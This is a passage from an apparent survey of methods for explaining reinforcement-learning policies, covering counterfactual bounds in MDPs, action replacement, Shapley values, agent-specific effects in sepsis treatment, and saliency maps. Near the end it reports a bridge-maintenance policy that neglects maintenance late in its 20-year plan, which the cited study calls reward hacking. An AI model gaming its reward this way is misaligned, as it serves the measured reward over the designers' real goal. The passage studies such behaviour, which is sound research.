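Lally and colleagues calculate the lowest and highest counterfactual probabilities that any causal model could give while still matching the MDP. Earlier methods had to solve an optimisation problem that grows exponentially with the size of the MDP. They prove that for MDPs the answer reduces to short formulas. If the observed transition had probability q and the alternative outcome has probability p under the new action, its counterfactual probability lies between

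max(0, (p − (1 − q))/q) and min(1, p/q).

With q = 0.9 and p = 0.5, this gives the 0.444 and 0.556 from the ice example, and with q = 0.1 it gives 0 and 1.

Such ranges can be too wide to be useful, especially over many steps, so Lally and colleagues usually also assume stability and what they call counterfactual monotonicity. Monotonicity means that observing an outcome cannot make it less likely in the alternative run, and that a possible outcome that did not occur cannot become more likely. In their three-state example, this keeps the probability of reaching state 2 at 0.6. On the ice, the range after a success narrows to between 0.5 and 0.556, and the probability after a failure is exactly 0.

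"Robust" therefore has a limited meaning. If slush is the real cause of the failures, the true answer after a failure is 1, and the narrowed range excludes it. Lally and colleagues provide formulas that don't require the assumptions, for cases where an expert rejects them. Across their five test environments, the average width of the range varied from 0.08 to 0.55 with both assumptions and from 0.10 to 0.65 with neither. In the noisiest environment, then, most individual questions can't be settled from the data, with or without the assumptions.

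To find a better sequence, they assume the worst case within the range at every step. Over 100 observed runs in the noisier of two grid worlds, the average worst-case value was −81 for their policies and −230 for Gumbel-max policies. In the sepsis model, the averages were 1,660 and −85. Their method is expected to do better on this measure because only it optimises for the worst case, but the gap shows how much worse a plan based on one causal model can do if another is true. Planning for the worst case can also lower the average outcome, as in one sepsis run with a catastrophic ending, for which the Gumbel-max policy did better on average. The formulas were between 4 and 251 times as fast as sampling Gumbel values.

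These ranges are still computed as if the transition probabilities were known exactly. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, October 2026) extends the method to probabilities estimated from data, each known only to lie within an interval. The extended method searches for the smallest set of changed actions that would have reached a target return under every MDP within those intervals and every causal model that fits the paper's assumptions. A changed dose that saves a sepsis patient under the best estimate of the probabilities may fail this test, because the same data could support a model in which the patient would have died anyway.

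### Continuous actions without a causal model

The searches above need a finite list of actions. Dong, Zhang and Feng address continuous actions, such as insulin doses, in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*. They measure the distance between two action sequences by adding up the relative change in each action. They then use reinforcement learning to train a new policy to earn a high reward while staying close to the recorded actions. The same policy can be used for many recorded runs, and the user can fix the action in certain states, for example where a doctor has prescribed a dose.

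They tested the method on simulated diabetes patients, with runs of 20 doses over an hour, and on Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. For each recorded run, they generated ten alternatives and counted a success if at least one earned a higher reward. With a single simulated patient, the method succeeded for 53 per cent of runs, compared with 44 per cent for running the original policy again. In Lunar Lander, the figures were 81 and 61 per cent. When gravity varied, they were 82 and 50 per cent.

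The comparison figures are high because the best of ten new attempts will often beat one recorded run, even without any search for better actions. Dong and colleagues' method has no causal model, and each alternative shares only its starting state with the recorded run. It therefore finds actions that could do better from the same start, but does not establish whether they would have done better in that particular hour.

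### When an average is enough

All the causal models that fit an MDP give the same averages. On the ice, the first row of the table gives 0.9 × 0.556 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.5 and the last gives 0.9 × 0.444 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.5. Oberst and Sontag prove that, in general, averaging the counterfactual outcome over observed runs gives the interventional average. Anyone choosing between policies, ranking decisions by importance or predicting how a changed policy will perform can therefore ignore the problem of the hidden luck.

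A causal model may still be useful for estimating averages, because comparing two actions under the same chance events reduces random variation. In training, Kim and colleagues compare the reward from each observed run with predicted rewards for other actions under the same chance events. They prove that any causal model consistent with the MDP leaves the training signal correct on average. Lorberbom, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, choose the causal model that makes estimates of the effect vary least. Low variation is a sensible criterion for estimating an average, but it is no evidence about what would have happened to one patient.

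For the same reason, a correct average doesn't show that the individual answers behind it are correct. In one of the grid worlds, Lally and colleagues predicted the return of a new policy from up to 100 runs of an old one. The true return fell between the averages of their lower and upper limits, and the Gumbel-max average was close to it. Another causal model that gave quite different answers for the individual runs would have passed the same test.

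An audit of one case needs those individual answers. Out of 1,000 slow deliveries across the ice, about 900 succeed and 100 fail. Driving fast would have ruined between 400 and 500 of the successes and saved between 0 and 100 of the failures, with a net loss of 400 in every case. The robot's rule is clearly a good one, but the customer with the lost parcel still doesn't know whether driving fast would have saved it. With a log of wheel slip, an auditor might be able to answer this by checking whether the robot skidded or got stuck. Without a log, the auditor can report that the probability lies anywhere from 0 to 1 and say which assumption about the ice would narrow that range.

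## When changing one decision at a time misleads

The effect of replacing a decision also depends on the rest of the policy, so even an exact figure can give the wrong idea of how much the decision matters. Replacing a vital decision can have no effect if another decision achieves the same result or a later one repairs the damage. An almost harmless alternative can have a large effect if it leads to situations that the policy handles badly.

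### Spare keys and double locks

A robot has to get through a locked door. On the way it passes two hooks, each holding a key, and its policy takes both keys. In one building the keys are copies, and either of them opens the door. In another building the door has two locks, and each key opens one of them. The robot's probability of getting through is then:

| Keys taken | Copies of one key | Two locks |
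|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Only one | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

With copies, the robot loses nothing by skipping just one key but loses everything by skipping both. A ranking by single replacements would put both decisions last, and anyone who simplified the policy by dropping its lowest-ranked decisions would leave the robot without a key. With two locks, each decision has an effect of 1, so the separate effects add up to 2, although the robot can lose only 1.

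Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* discusses a similar problem in elections. If a candidate wins 11–0, changing one vote doesn't change the winner, so no single vote seems to have caused the victory. The paper defines a vote's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change for the outcome to depend on that vote. In an 11–0 election, five other voters have to switch before a vote becomes decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each voter on the winning side has a responsibility of 1. By this measure, the decision to take a key scores 1/2 if the keys are copies and 1 if the door has two locks.

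### Dividing the total between decisions

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is a player's average contribution over all orders in which the players could join. Here the players are decisions. A decision that has joined uses the policy's own action, and one that has not uses the reference action. If v(S) is the expected outcome when only the decisions in the set S have joined, the Shapley value of decision i is

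φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where n is the number of decisions, |S| is the number in S, and the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The order of joining has nothing to do with the order in time.

*Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* (2026) lists the four properties that together uniquely determine this formula. The values add up to the difference between v with all players and v with none, players with equal contributions get equal values, a player who never changes the outcome gets zero, and when two games are added together, each player's value is the sum of that player's values in the separate games. *SAVOIR* (2026) uses Shapley values to divide the credit for a conversation among a dialogue agent's utterances.

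With two keys, the decisions can join in only two orders. If the keys are copies, the first decision to join contributes 1 and the second contributes 0. If the door has two locks, the first contributes 0 and the second contributes 1. Each decision therefore averages 1/2 in both buildings. The scores now add up to the right total, but a decision the robot could do without gets the same score as one it needs.

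An interaction term brings back the difference:

v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither).

This term is −1 for the copies and +1 for the two locks. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) averages a similar term over different contexts to study how a robot policy combines information from earlier and later phases of a task. A positive value suggests that two pieces of information complement each other, and a negative one that they overlap or interfere. The same calculation also works for decisions.

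Shapley values also average over mixtures of actions that nobody would use. The delivery robot's policy succeeds with probability 0.98, compared with 0.97 for a default of taking the long route and driving fast. The Shapley values are 0.04 for driving slowly on the ice, 0.02 for driving slowly on the dry floor and −0.05 for taking the short route, which add up to the improvement of 0.01. But the short route gets a negative score even though giving it up would make the policy worse. In four of the six possible orders of switching from the default to the policy's actions, the short route is introduced while the robot still drives fast on at least one of the two surfaces.

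The number of sets doubles with every decision, so 20 decisions require more than a million values of v. For longer runs, one has to sample the orders.

### When the policy repairs the damage

After a replacement, the policy's later decisions may compensate for the change. In Gross's platelet model, smaller orders may have done so little harm because the policy ordered more later in the week. Similarly, a language model may regenerate a sentence that was deleted from its reasoning. A small effect then shows that the policy recovers well, but it is weak evidence about the decision itself.

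We can separate the two in the simplified blood bank, where hospitals want one or two units on the first day and one on the second. Suppose we change the careful policy's first order from two units to three. At least one unit is then left over, so the policy orders nothing for the second day. The "usual" second order below is the one the policy would place after a first order of two, given the same demand.

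| First order | Second order | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Usual (0 or 1) | 0 |
| 3 | Usual (0 or 1) | −1 |
| 3 | None | −0.5 |
| 2 | None | −2.5 |

If the second order stays the same, the extra unit costs 1. The policy's response recovers 0.5, which leaves a replacement effect of 0.5.

Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001) explains why such splits are difficult. One can measure a direct effect by holding constant everything between the action and the outcome, which here is the second order, but this method cannot isolate an indirect effect. Pearl instead keeps the original action and lets the later variables change as they would have after the other action. In the last row of the table, the bank therefore orders two units and then none. Hospitals go short half of the time, so the indirect effect is −2.5. Ordering none looks harmful here because that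 response suits a larger first order.

The same total of −0.5 can therefore be split into −1 from the first order and +0.5 from the response, or −2.5 from the response and +2 from the first order. Finding out whether a policy compensates requires the first split. A simulator can compute it by replaying the original later actions after the replacement, with the same chance events.

Replaying actions can also create situations that would never arise. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) discuss an assassin who poisons a victim's coffee only after seeing a bodyguard add an antidote. Removing the antidote but keeping the poison makes the antidote seem to have saved the victim's life, even though the assassin would not have used the poison without the antidote there. Their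 definition of a cause takes into account what each agent knew when it acted. In simulations of the card game Goofspiel, correcting for such problems changed the players' degrees of responsibility, with a maximum total change of between 50 and 112 per cent, depending on the method.

### When someone else makes the later decisions

Compensation raises questions of accountability when several people or systems act in turn. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic et al., 2023) simulates an AI system that recommends treatments for sepsis and a clinician who can override it. Even if a different recommendation would have saved a patient whose treatment failed, the alternative treatment need not have been any better. The new recommendation might have helped only by prompting the clinician to act differently.

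To measure the part of the effect that passes through the clinician, they compare three versions of the run:

1. The AI makes the different recommendation, and everyone responds naturally.
2. The AI makes its original recommendation, as in the observed run.
3. The AI acts throughout as in the observed run, but after the recommendation the clinician acts as in the first version.

The clinician-specific effect is the third version's outcome minus the second's. An older method uses only two versions, in which the clinician sees the new recommendation but the patient's condition develops as if the AI had made the old one. A clinician who ignores the AI and looks only at the patient would not respond to this change, so the measured effect would always be zero. In reality, that clinician might have overridden the AI a day later because the new treatment had changed the patient's condition.

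Triantafyllou and colleagues ask counterfactual questions about one run, so they need an assumption about chance. They assume that outcomes have a fixed order and that a higher value of the chance factor never leads to a lower outcome. In a test with six simulated agents, using a wrong order could cause considerable errors.

An experiment in a sepsis simulator found 9,197 alternative actions that would each have given a failed treatment at least an 80 per cent chance of success. When the clinician's trust in the AI was set fairly high, at 0.6, close to 40 per cent of the AI's alternative actions also had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. In those cases, the change in the clinician's behaviour would probably have saved the patient even if the AI's actions had stayed the same. The average clinician-specific effect fell as trust rose, because a more trusting clinician overrides the AI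 less often.

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) divides the whole effect of changing an action into two parts. The first is the effect of changing everyone's later actions while keeping the original action, as in the last row of the blood bank table. The rest passes through the state. In one failed treatment, if the clinician had chosen differently at step 10, the treatment would have succeeded with probability 0.82. Later decisions accounted for 0.374 of this (45.6 per cent) and the patient's condition for 0.446 (54.4 per cent).

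Triantafyllou and colleagues use Shapley values to divide the first part of the effect between the AI and the clinician, because their separate effects do not sum to their joint effect. In a test on 8,728 alternative actions, the sum differed from the joint effect by up to 95 per cent. In the example, the AI's responses account for about 26.5 per cent of the whole effect. The researchers suggest that a clinician who could not have foreseen those responses should bear only the other 73.5 per cent of the blame.

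Such exact percentages need care, because splitting the effect the other way can even reverse the signs, as the blood bank example shows. The two ways also gave different results in their grid-world experiment, where a language model instructs two agents that fetch and deliver objects. Forcing one agent to pick up a different object led the language model to send that agent to a different destination. The language model's share of the effect was still zero, because it acts only through the two agents. An agent's share can therefore be zero even when it responds to a change and passes the effect on.

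### States the policy never met in training

Replacing an action can also lead to states the policy has never learned to handle. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with an agent that played Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. They let it play for 100 to 900 steps, made it take 10 or 20 random actions, and returned control to the policy. The agent's network consistently overestimated the value of the resulting states. Effects calculated from such a network's action values would be too small, while rollouts would count all the later mistakes the policy makes because the states are unfamiliar.

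One agent got more varied training by starting each training game with 50 random actions. It scored almost twice as much as the standard agent when it took over from human players or when the game began with a slightly altered board.

Robot policies still often fail to recover once a task has started to go wrong. In *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 simulated situations where this had happened, for example because the arm had lost its grip. They recreated each situation by replaying the actions that led to it, then let a policy continue. On the LIBERO tasks, the UnifoLM policy succeeded in 98.83 per cent of attempts from the normal start but only 48 per cent from these situations. The success rate of the best of the six policies, π₀.₅, fell from 94.17 to 64.4 per cent.

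Most of the LIBERO test situations were created by adding random errors to a policy's movements during the first 150 steps, which is close to action replacement. The success rates do not show the average effect of such errors, because Li and colleagues left out cases where the policy soon recovered and kept only situations from which four reference policies recovered in 10 to 90 per cent of trials.

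Having another policy take over shows how much of the loss is due to the original policy. On the RoboTwin tasks, each of four policies recovered from only 15 to 20 per cent of the situations it had caused, while the best of the other policies recovered from 58 to 70 per cent of the same situations. The comparison favours the other policies, because the situations come from runs in which the original policy failed, but it still shows that many of the situations were recoverable. In another test, on LIBERO, a separately trained controller took over from π₀.₅ for 30 steps and then handed back control. This raised the recovery rate from 64.4 to 71.2 per cent, so brief help was sometimes enough for the same policy to finish the task.

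### Finding decisions that matter together

Testing every combination of decisions would take far too long, so some methods replace many decisions at once. Cheng and colleagues do this with masks, but if there are two copies of a key, a mask might keep the policy's action at only one of the hooks. The method would then rate that decision as important and the other as unimportant, even though the two are interchangeable.

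Levin and Chockler look for clusters of states instead. They run the policy many times, each time switching a random set of states to a default action, which is to repeat the previous action. If a run succeeds with most states on the default, they record the states that kept the policy's own action. If a run fails with only a few states on the default, they record those few.

Every state in a recorded set then gets a score. In successful sets, the score rises with the reward. In failed sets, the score is negative, and it is most negative when the reward is lowest. States that appear in many sets count for less, an idea borrowed from document search, where common words are a poor guide to what a text is about.

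Levin and Chockler group the states into clusters by applying principal component analysis, which finds quantities that vary together, to these scores. From each of the leading components, they take a fixed share of the states, choosing those with the largest coefficients regardless of sign. They rank the clusters by testing policies that keep the original policy's actions in one cluster and use the default everywhere else. Coefficients with the same sign suggest that states score highly in the same sets, and opposite signs suggest that they do so in different sets. Because the selection ignores sign, a cluster may contain both decisions that depend on each other and decisions that can substitute for each other.

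They made three versions of the ranking, using the successful sets, the failed sets and both combined. In Bowling, all three needed fewer states than fault localisation. The version based on failures did about as well as ranking states by frequency, measured by the share of steps that used the policy's own action. It needed a smaller share than the frequency ranking to reach 80 per cent of the original reward, but a larger share to reach 95 per cent.

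The results were better in Krull, where the version based on successes beat every other method when measured by share of steps. In many other Atari games, clustering beat fault localisation or the frequency ranking but not both. Levin and Chockler infer that some states in Krull are neither especially frequent nor important individually but matter a lot together. One could test this by replacing the decisions in a cluster one at a time and then all at once. If the decisions can compensate for each other, the joint loss should be larger than the sum of the separate losses.

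### How to tell the explanations apart

The easiest check is how often the policy visits the state where the decision is changed, since a small effect measured from the start of a run may only mean that the policy rarely reaches that state. One can also check the states that follow the replacement. If few of them appear in a large sample of ordinary runs, they may be unfamiliar to the policy. In games with image inputs, exact states seldom recur, but one can compare the activations in the network's last layer with those from training. In the Amidar experiments, the agent did worst where the activations differed most from those in training.

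If the local effect is small too, the next step is to replay the original later actions after the replacement. A much larger loss than before means that the policy normally compensates for the change. If the loss stays small, another decision may already have the same effect, and replacing decisions jointly can reveal it. Twenty decisions form 190 pairs, which is often few enough to test, but testing pairs would miss redundancy among three decisions, as when a robot picks up three copies of a key and needs only one.

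To find the most damaging changes to larger groups of decisions, one could adapt the search for the best k changes in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* by replacing the maximum in its formula with a minimum. Later decisions could not offset the damage because they stay as recorded.

When replacing one decision causes a large loss, a better policy might have avoided that loss by acting differently afterward. Suppose a robot at a junction succeeds with probability 0.95, which is the best any policy could do. If it instead turns into an unfamiliar side corridor, its policy succeeds with probability 0.2, while the best possible policy would succeed with probability 0.9. The replacement effect is 0.75 with the robot's own policy and 0.05 with the best one, so almost all of the loss comes from poor driving in the side corridor. A model checker can calculate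 the best continuation in a small model. Otherwise, a strong policy from another source can take over, as in the robot experiments, although its failure would not prove that no policy could have succeeded. To improve the robot, an engineer should train it in the side corridor, but until then the robot is right to avoid that turn.

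## How feature importance compares with action replacement

Saulières describes an earlier survey by Dazeley and colleagues that divides explanations into those about an agent's perception and those about its actions. Feature importance belongs to the first group and action replacement to the second. A feature's score, high or low, doesn't show whether the decision matters.

### Ways to score a feature

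A feature is one part of the policy's input, such as the day of the week or the number of fresh platelets in stock. Gradient saliency measures how quickly the network's output changes when a feature changes very slightly. If o is the policy's input and fᵢ is one of its features, the score is

|∂π(o)/∂fᵢ|,

where π(o) stands for the network's output. This is quick to compute but requires access to the inside of the network. It also measures a change in the output scores, which may be too small to change the action.

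Perturbation makes a larger change to the input. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) describes two versions for policies that play video games. One blurs a small region of the screen and measures how much the policy's output changes. The other covers a whole object, such as an enemy, with the background colour and measures the change in the action values. Both produce a saliency map, a picture that highlights the regions with the largest effect.

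Permutation replaces a feature's value in each state with a value from another state. For the blood bank, one could shuffle the values for the stock of fresh units across states, keep all other features fixed, and count how often the policy places a different order.

These methods examine only the policy's output. A fourth method removes a feature and then measures the results of the policy's behaviour. In the platelet study, Gross sets all the network's weights from one input to zero, then recalculates the risk of a stockout in the same way as for a replaced action.

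### A vital decision that depends on nothing

The delivery robot drives slowly on both ice and dry floor. Suppose it has a sensor that reports which surface it is on. Shuffling or removing the sensor's reading never changes the robot's speed, so the reading has no importance for the choice. But driving slowly on ice matters, because driving fast there lowers the chance of success from 0.9 to 0.5.

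The opposite can happen in the corridor, where the robot succeeds with probability 0.97 at either speed. Suppose another robot takes the long route and passes a sign there that is green or red with equal probability. It drives slowly if the sign is green and fast if it is red. The colour determines the speed, but replacing one speed with the other leaves the probability of success at 0.97.

The two methods still disagree when feature importance is measured by the outcome instead of the choice. In both examples, hiding the feature leaves the success rate unchanged, so an outcome-based feature score is zero. This is because the robot would drive slowly on the ice anyway, and its speed makes no difference in the corridor.

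A third robot drives slowly on ice and fast on dry floor. If the sensor fails, we have to assume how the robot would drive, and one option is to use its average behaviour. The robot takes the short route, which leads to ice in a fifth of runs, so without the sensor it would drive slowly with probability 0.2. Its chance of success on the ice would then be 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58, which is 0.32 lower than the 0.9 it has with the sensor.

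| Situation | Hidden feature | Probability of the usual speed when the feature is hidden | Local effect of the other speed | Loss from hiding the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On ice, robot always drives slowly | Surface | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| On ice, robot drives slowly only on ice | Surface | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| In the corridor, speed follows the sign | Sign | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The last column follows from the two before it. Let μ(a) be the probability that the policy would choose action a in state s with the feature hidden. If no run visits s more than once, hiding the feature there lowers the expected outcome by

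V(s) − Σ μ(a) Q(s,a) = Σ μ(a) [V(s) − Q(s,a)].

The expression in square brackets is the local effect of replacing the policy's choice with action a. The loss from hiding a feature is therefore an average of these effects, weighted by how likely the policy is to take each action when the feature is hidden. The loss can be zero because the choice would stay the same, the alternatives are equally good, or gains and losses cancel out.

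The loss can also be negative. On dry floor, the third robot drives fast and succeeds with probability 0.95. With the sensor off, it would sometimes drive slowly, and the probability would rise to 0.96. The sensor reading strongly affects the robot's choice there, but it lowers the chance of success.

### Shapley values over features

When two features carry the same information, removing either one alone may change nothing, just as the robot with two copies of a key needs only one. The Shapley values used earlier to divide an outcome between decisions can handle this if applied to features instead.

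The result depends on what v(S) measures when the policy knows only the features in the set S. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish three possibilities:

- Behaviour: the probability that the policy chooses a particular action.
- Outcome: the expected return if the policy knows only those features whenever it visits the state in question, and everything in all other states.
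- Prediction: an observer's estimate of the return, given only those features.

The SVERL framework extends *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), an earlier paper by the same researchers. The main example for SVERL is a self-driving car that follows road signs, each showing a direction and a distance. The first sign points right and shows 10 miles, but turning left reaches the destination by an equally long route. The second sign points left and shows 2 miles, and turning right there leads off the map. Each turn subtracts 1 from the return and reaching the destination adds 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second.

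Suppose the car follows the arrow and turns at random if it can't see one. At the first junction, the arrow raises the probability of turning right from 0.5 to 1, so its behaviour score is 0.5. Its outcome score is 0 because both turns lead to a return of 8. At the second junction, a wrong turn gives a return of −1, so a random turn gives 4 on average and the arrow's outcome score is 5. Action replacement gives 0 at the first junction and 10 at the second. The outcome score at the second junction is half as large because a car that can't see the arrow still turns the correct way half the time.

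Prediction scores can differ greatly from both. In a game of noughts and crosses between two perfect players, every position leads to a draw. Beechey and colleagues analyse a position where the agent must block a line or lose. The opponent's two marks in that line have the highest outcome scores, because without them the agent might not block. All nine squares have a prediction score of zero, because a draw is the correct forecast whatever is on the board. Yet if the agent replaced the blocking move with any other, it would lose. A Shapley analysis of a policy's estimated value therefore shows what the forecast depends on, but may miss the decision that brings about the predicted result. Beechey and colleagues find that earlier applications of Shapley values to reinforcement learning often left it unclear which of these they explained, and that none explained outcomes.

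### What "not knowing" a feature means

A policy network needs a value for every input, so hiding a feature means replacing its value. SVERL averages the policy's behaviour over the states the policy visits that match the known features. Beechey and colleagues prove that, of all approximations using only those features, this average is the closest to the original policy by squared error.

SVERL can credit a feature that the network never uses. The car in the example sees only two signs, "10 miles" with a right arrow and "2 miles" with a left arrow, so either part of the sign is enough to determine the turn. SVERL therefore credits the distance and the arrow with 2.5 each for the outcome at the second junction, even if the network ignores the distance.

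The alternative is to draw the hidden values independently from other states. An unused feature then always scores zero, but the network may receive a sign that never occurs, such as a right arrow with 2 miles, and its response may have little to do with its normal behaviour. Beechey and colleagues prefer their own method for this reason, though they accept that the choice may depend on the user. Someone checking whether a loan policy reads a particular field needs the independent version or direct access to the network, while someone who wants to know what information would be enough to reproduce the policy's decisions needs Beechey and colleagues' method.

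Action replacement requires choosing a reference action rather than a way to fill in missing information, and that choice can change the result just as much.

Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because each outcome score requires the value of a policy for every set of features. Beechey and colleagues describe their Minesweeper example, a four-by-four board with 16 features and about 175,000 states, as close to the limit for exact calculation. Those 16 features form 65,536 sets, while the 47 features of the sepsis model would form about 141 trillion. Larger problems require sampling, and *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is about such approximations.

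### What the platelet policy looks at

In the platelet study, replacing the 14-unit orders barely changed the stockout risk. Removing features did much more.

| Removed feature | Change in stockout risk | Change in risk of full stock |
|---|---|---|
| Units with five days left | +1,048% | −3% |
| Units with four days left | +883% | +22% |
| Units with one day left | Slight fall | +37% |
| Pending order | None | None |

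The first two rows correspond to stockout risks of about 0.33 and 0.29, up from 0.029. Removing the day of the week, or the number of units with one or two days left, lowered the risk by up to 30 per cent. Gross concludes that the policy relies heavily on information about fresh stock to avoid shortages.

The ratio of the two figures has no useful meaning, because they measure changes of very different sizes. The replacement swaps one order size for one particular alternative, while removing an input can change any order in any state, by any amount, throughout the 200 steps. The thousandfold difference therefore doesn't show that this information is a thousand times as important as the 14-unit orders.

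The increase in shortage risk is also surprising. Without the input for fresh units, the network always receives a zero, as if the bank had none. A sensible policy would then order more, which should make shortages rarer. The rule that replaces an impossible order with no order may explain the increase. If the bank has 20 units but the network's inputs add up to only 8, the network may order 15, which the model turns into no order, making a shortage more likely. The small fall in the risk of full stock is consistent with this, but Gross does not report how often the rule applies.

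Alternatively, the zero itself may distort the network's output. Because there are no orders at weekends, having no five-day units is normal on a Monday but may be very unusual on a Wednesday. Beechey and colleagues warn that a policy won't necessarily treat a fixed placeholder as "unknown" unless it was trained to. Drawing the missing value from states with similar stock on the same weekday would be a fairer test.

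The pending order is a different case. In the model, each order arrives before the policy places the next one, so the input for the pending order should by then be either zero or a copy of the number of five-day units. Either way it adds no information, and if it is always zero, removing it can't change an order. Gross instead suggests that the policy has learned to work out what it needs from the stock alone.

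The permutation test nevertheless ranked the pending order as the most important feature in some states, and the policy takes about 9.5 steps on average to reach the first of them. This is probably because of the daily demand step, when an order is pending but nobody can place another. The network still produces an output at that step, and shuffling the input may change it, but the output has no effect in the model. If that is the reason, the pending order is an example from a real study of the same problem as the corridor sign.

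Action replacement could show how removing the fresh-stock input increases the risk of stockouts. The removal affects stockouts only by changing orders, so one could list every state where the order changes and calculate the local effect of each new order. The performance difference identity implies that these effects, weighted by how often the altered policy visits each state, add up to the whole increase in risk. If most of the total came from impossible orders, the 1,048 per cent figure would reflect the model's substitution rule more than the policy's use of fresh stock.

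### An optimal policy with a worrying habit

Both feature tests ranked the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours as the most important input to the sepsis policy that Gross trained. Removing it changed the survival probability far more than removing any other feature, and it ranked first in 93.4 per cent of states in the permutation test. Gross suspects that the policy mostly continues or adjusts the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition, and that it might therefore fail with other patients.

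Action replacement would not reveal this risk. The policy's survival probability in the model is 0.8751, the highest any policy can achieve, so no replacement in a state the policy reaches can improve on it. The decisions are right for this model, but they might not be if the relationship between previous doses and patients' needs changed.

However, the feature scores do not prove that the policy uses a crude rule. The model groups patients into 716 clinical states, each with fixed values for all 47 features, so the previous dose may partly serve to identify the state. The network could have learned the correct treatment for that state from several other features. One could test for a crude rule directly in a model where the recorded dose and the patient's condition can vary separately, by changing only the dose and checking whether the recommendation becomes harmful.

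### Why a saliency ranking can mislead: three bridges

For the bridge policy, Gross averaged gradient saliency over 22,394 reachable states. The year had the highest average (2.53), followed by the position in the four-year budget cycle (2.41), the condition of bridge 1 (2.09), the remaining budget (1.46), and the conditions of bridges 2 and 3 (1.28 and 0.88).

The feature importance ranking depends on the units. A gradient measures the effect of a one-unit change, but the year runs from 0 to 20, a bridge's condition from 0 to 9, and the position in the cycle only from 0 to 3. Multiplying each score by the feature's range would move the position in the cycle from second place to sixth. Each score is also an average over states that can differ widely. For the year, the standard deviation is 7.9, three times the mean, so a few very sensitive states probably contribute much of the score. Since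 every reachable state counts equally, the policy may rarely visit those states.

A feature that never changes can still have a positive score. One input records whether the model has finished assigning the bridges their starting conditions. It plays no part in the decisions after the first step, but its average saliency is 0.64 because the gradient measures how the network would respond to a change that cannot happen in the model.

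Gross also replaced the ten condition levels of bridge 1 with three, which changed the probability of a bridge failure only from 0.03547 to 0.03542. The policy's input still distinguished good, middling and poor condition, so the test shows only that finer distinctions have almost no effect on failures. This is compatible with the high saliency, because failures might be far more common if the policy had no information about bridge 1.

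Gross concluded from the saliency scores that the policy is biased towards bridge 1 and may neglect bridge 3. When only bridge 3 was in poor condition, its condition ranked sixth out of seven features. But the policy's most common choice, in 33.6 per cent of states, is a minor repair for bridges 1 and 2 and a major repair for bridge 3. If a policy gives bridge 3 the more thorough repair almost regardless of its condition, that condition has little effect on the choice, just as ice has no effect on the speed chosen by the robot that always drives slowly. To find out whether the policy neglects bridge 3, one would calculate that bridge's probability of failure separately and replace the repairs it receives when it is in poor condition.

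The most informative feature test in the study altered the year in the policy's input. When Gross set the year so that the policy always acted as if it was in the last four years of the 20-year plan, the probability of failure rose from 0.0355 to 0.07535. Setting it to any of the earlier budget cycles did not change the probability. The policy evidently does less effective maintenance when the input year is near the end of the plan. Gross calls this reward hacking (earning reward in a way the designer did not intend), since failures after year 20 do not reduce the policy's reward.

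This test replaces each year with one in the same position of the budget cycle, so the inputs stay consistent. In a similar test, Gross fixed the position in the cycle but left the year unchanged, so the two inputs often contradicted each other. The probability of using up the budget then ranged from 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.9 × 10⁻⁶. Gross interprets the pattern as evidence about when the policy tends to spend, but it could partly reflect the network's response to impossible dates.

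The test applied the policy's late neglect to all 20 years, so the figure of 0.07535 also does not measure the effect of that neglect in the years when it actually occurs. Replacing the actions in the last four years with those the policy takes in the previous cycle would measure that effect. The result for the earlier cycles suggests that this replacement would hardly change the number of failures before year 20. The damage from the neglect would come after year 20, which the model does not cover.

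### Putting saliency maps to the test

Atrey and colleagues examined how researchers used saliency maps of game-playing policies. Among 90 papers, they found 11 that used such maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. These papers made 46 claims in total. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three had support from any further experiment.

They then tested three such explanations (gradient, perturbation and object-based maps) in versions of Atari games whose contents they could edit. They changed the game itself instead of blurring pixels, because blurring produces screens that never occur in play.

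In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Agents often make a gap in the wall and score heavily by sending the ball through it. The gap stands out on saliency maps, so a popular claim is that the agent has learned to aim at it. Atrey and colleagues reasoned that, if this were true, the gap should stand out wherever it is. But the saliency around the gap weakened when they moved the bricks to the left and strengthened when they moved them to the right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern.

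In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues altered the score in four ways, including fixing it for the whole game and changing it to random numbers. The agent's reward fell by differing amounts, but the score's saliency hardly changed. The correlation between the changes in reward and saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27, and was statistically significant in only one case. The third test examined enemies, which seemed more salient when they were close to the player. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between distance and saliency, and moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on their saliency.

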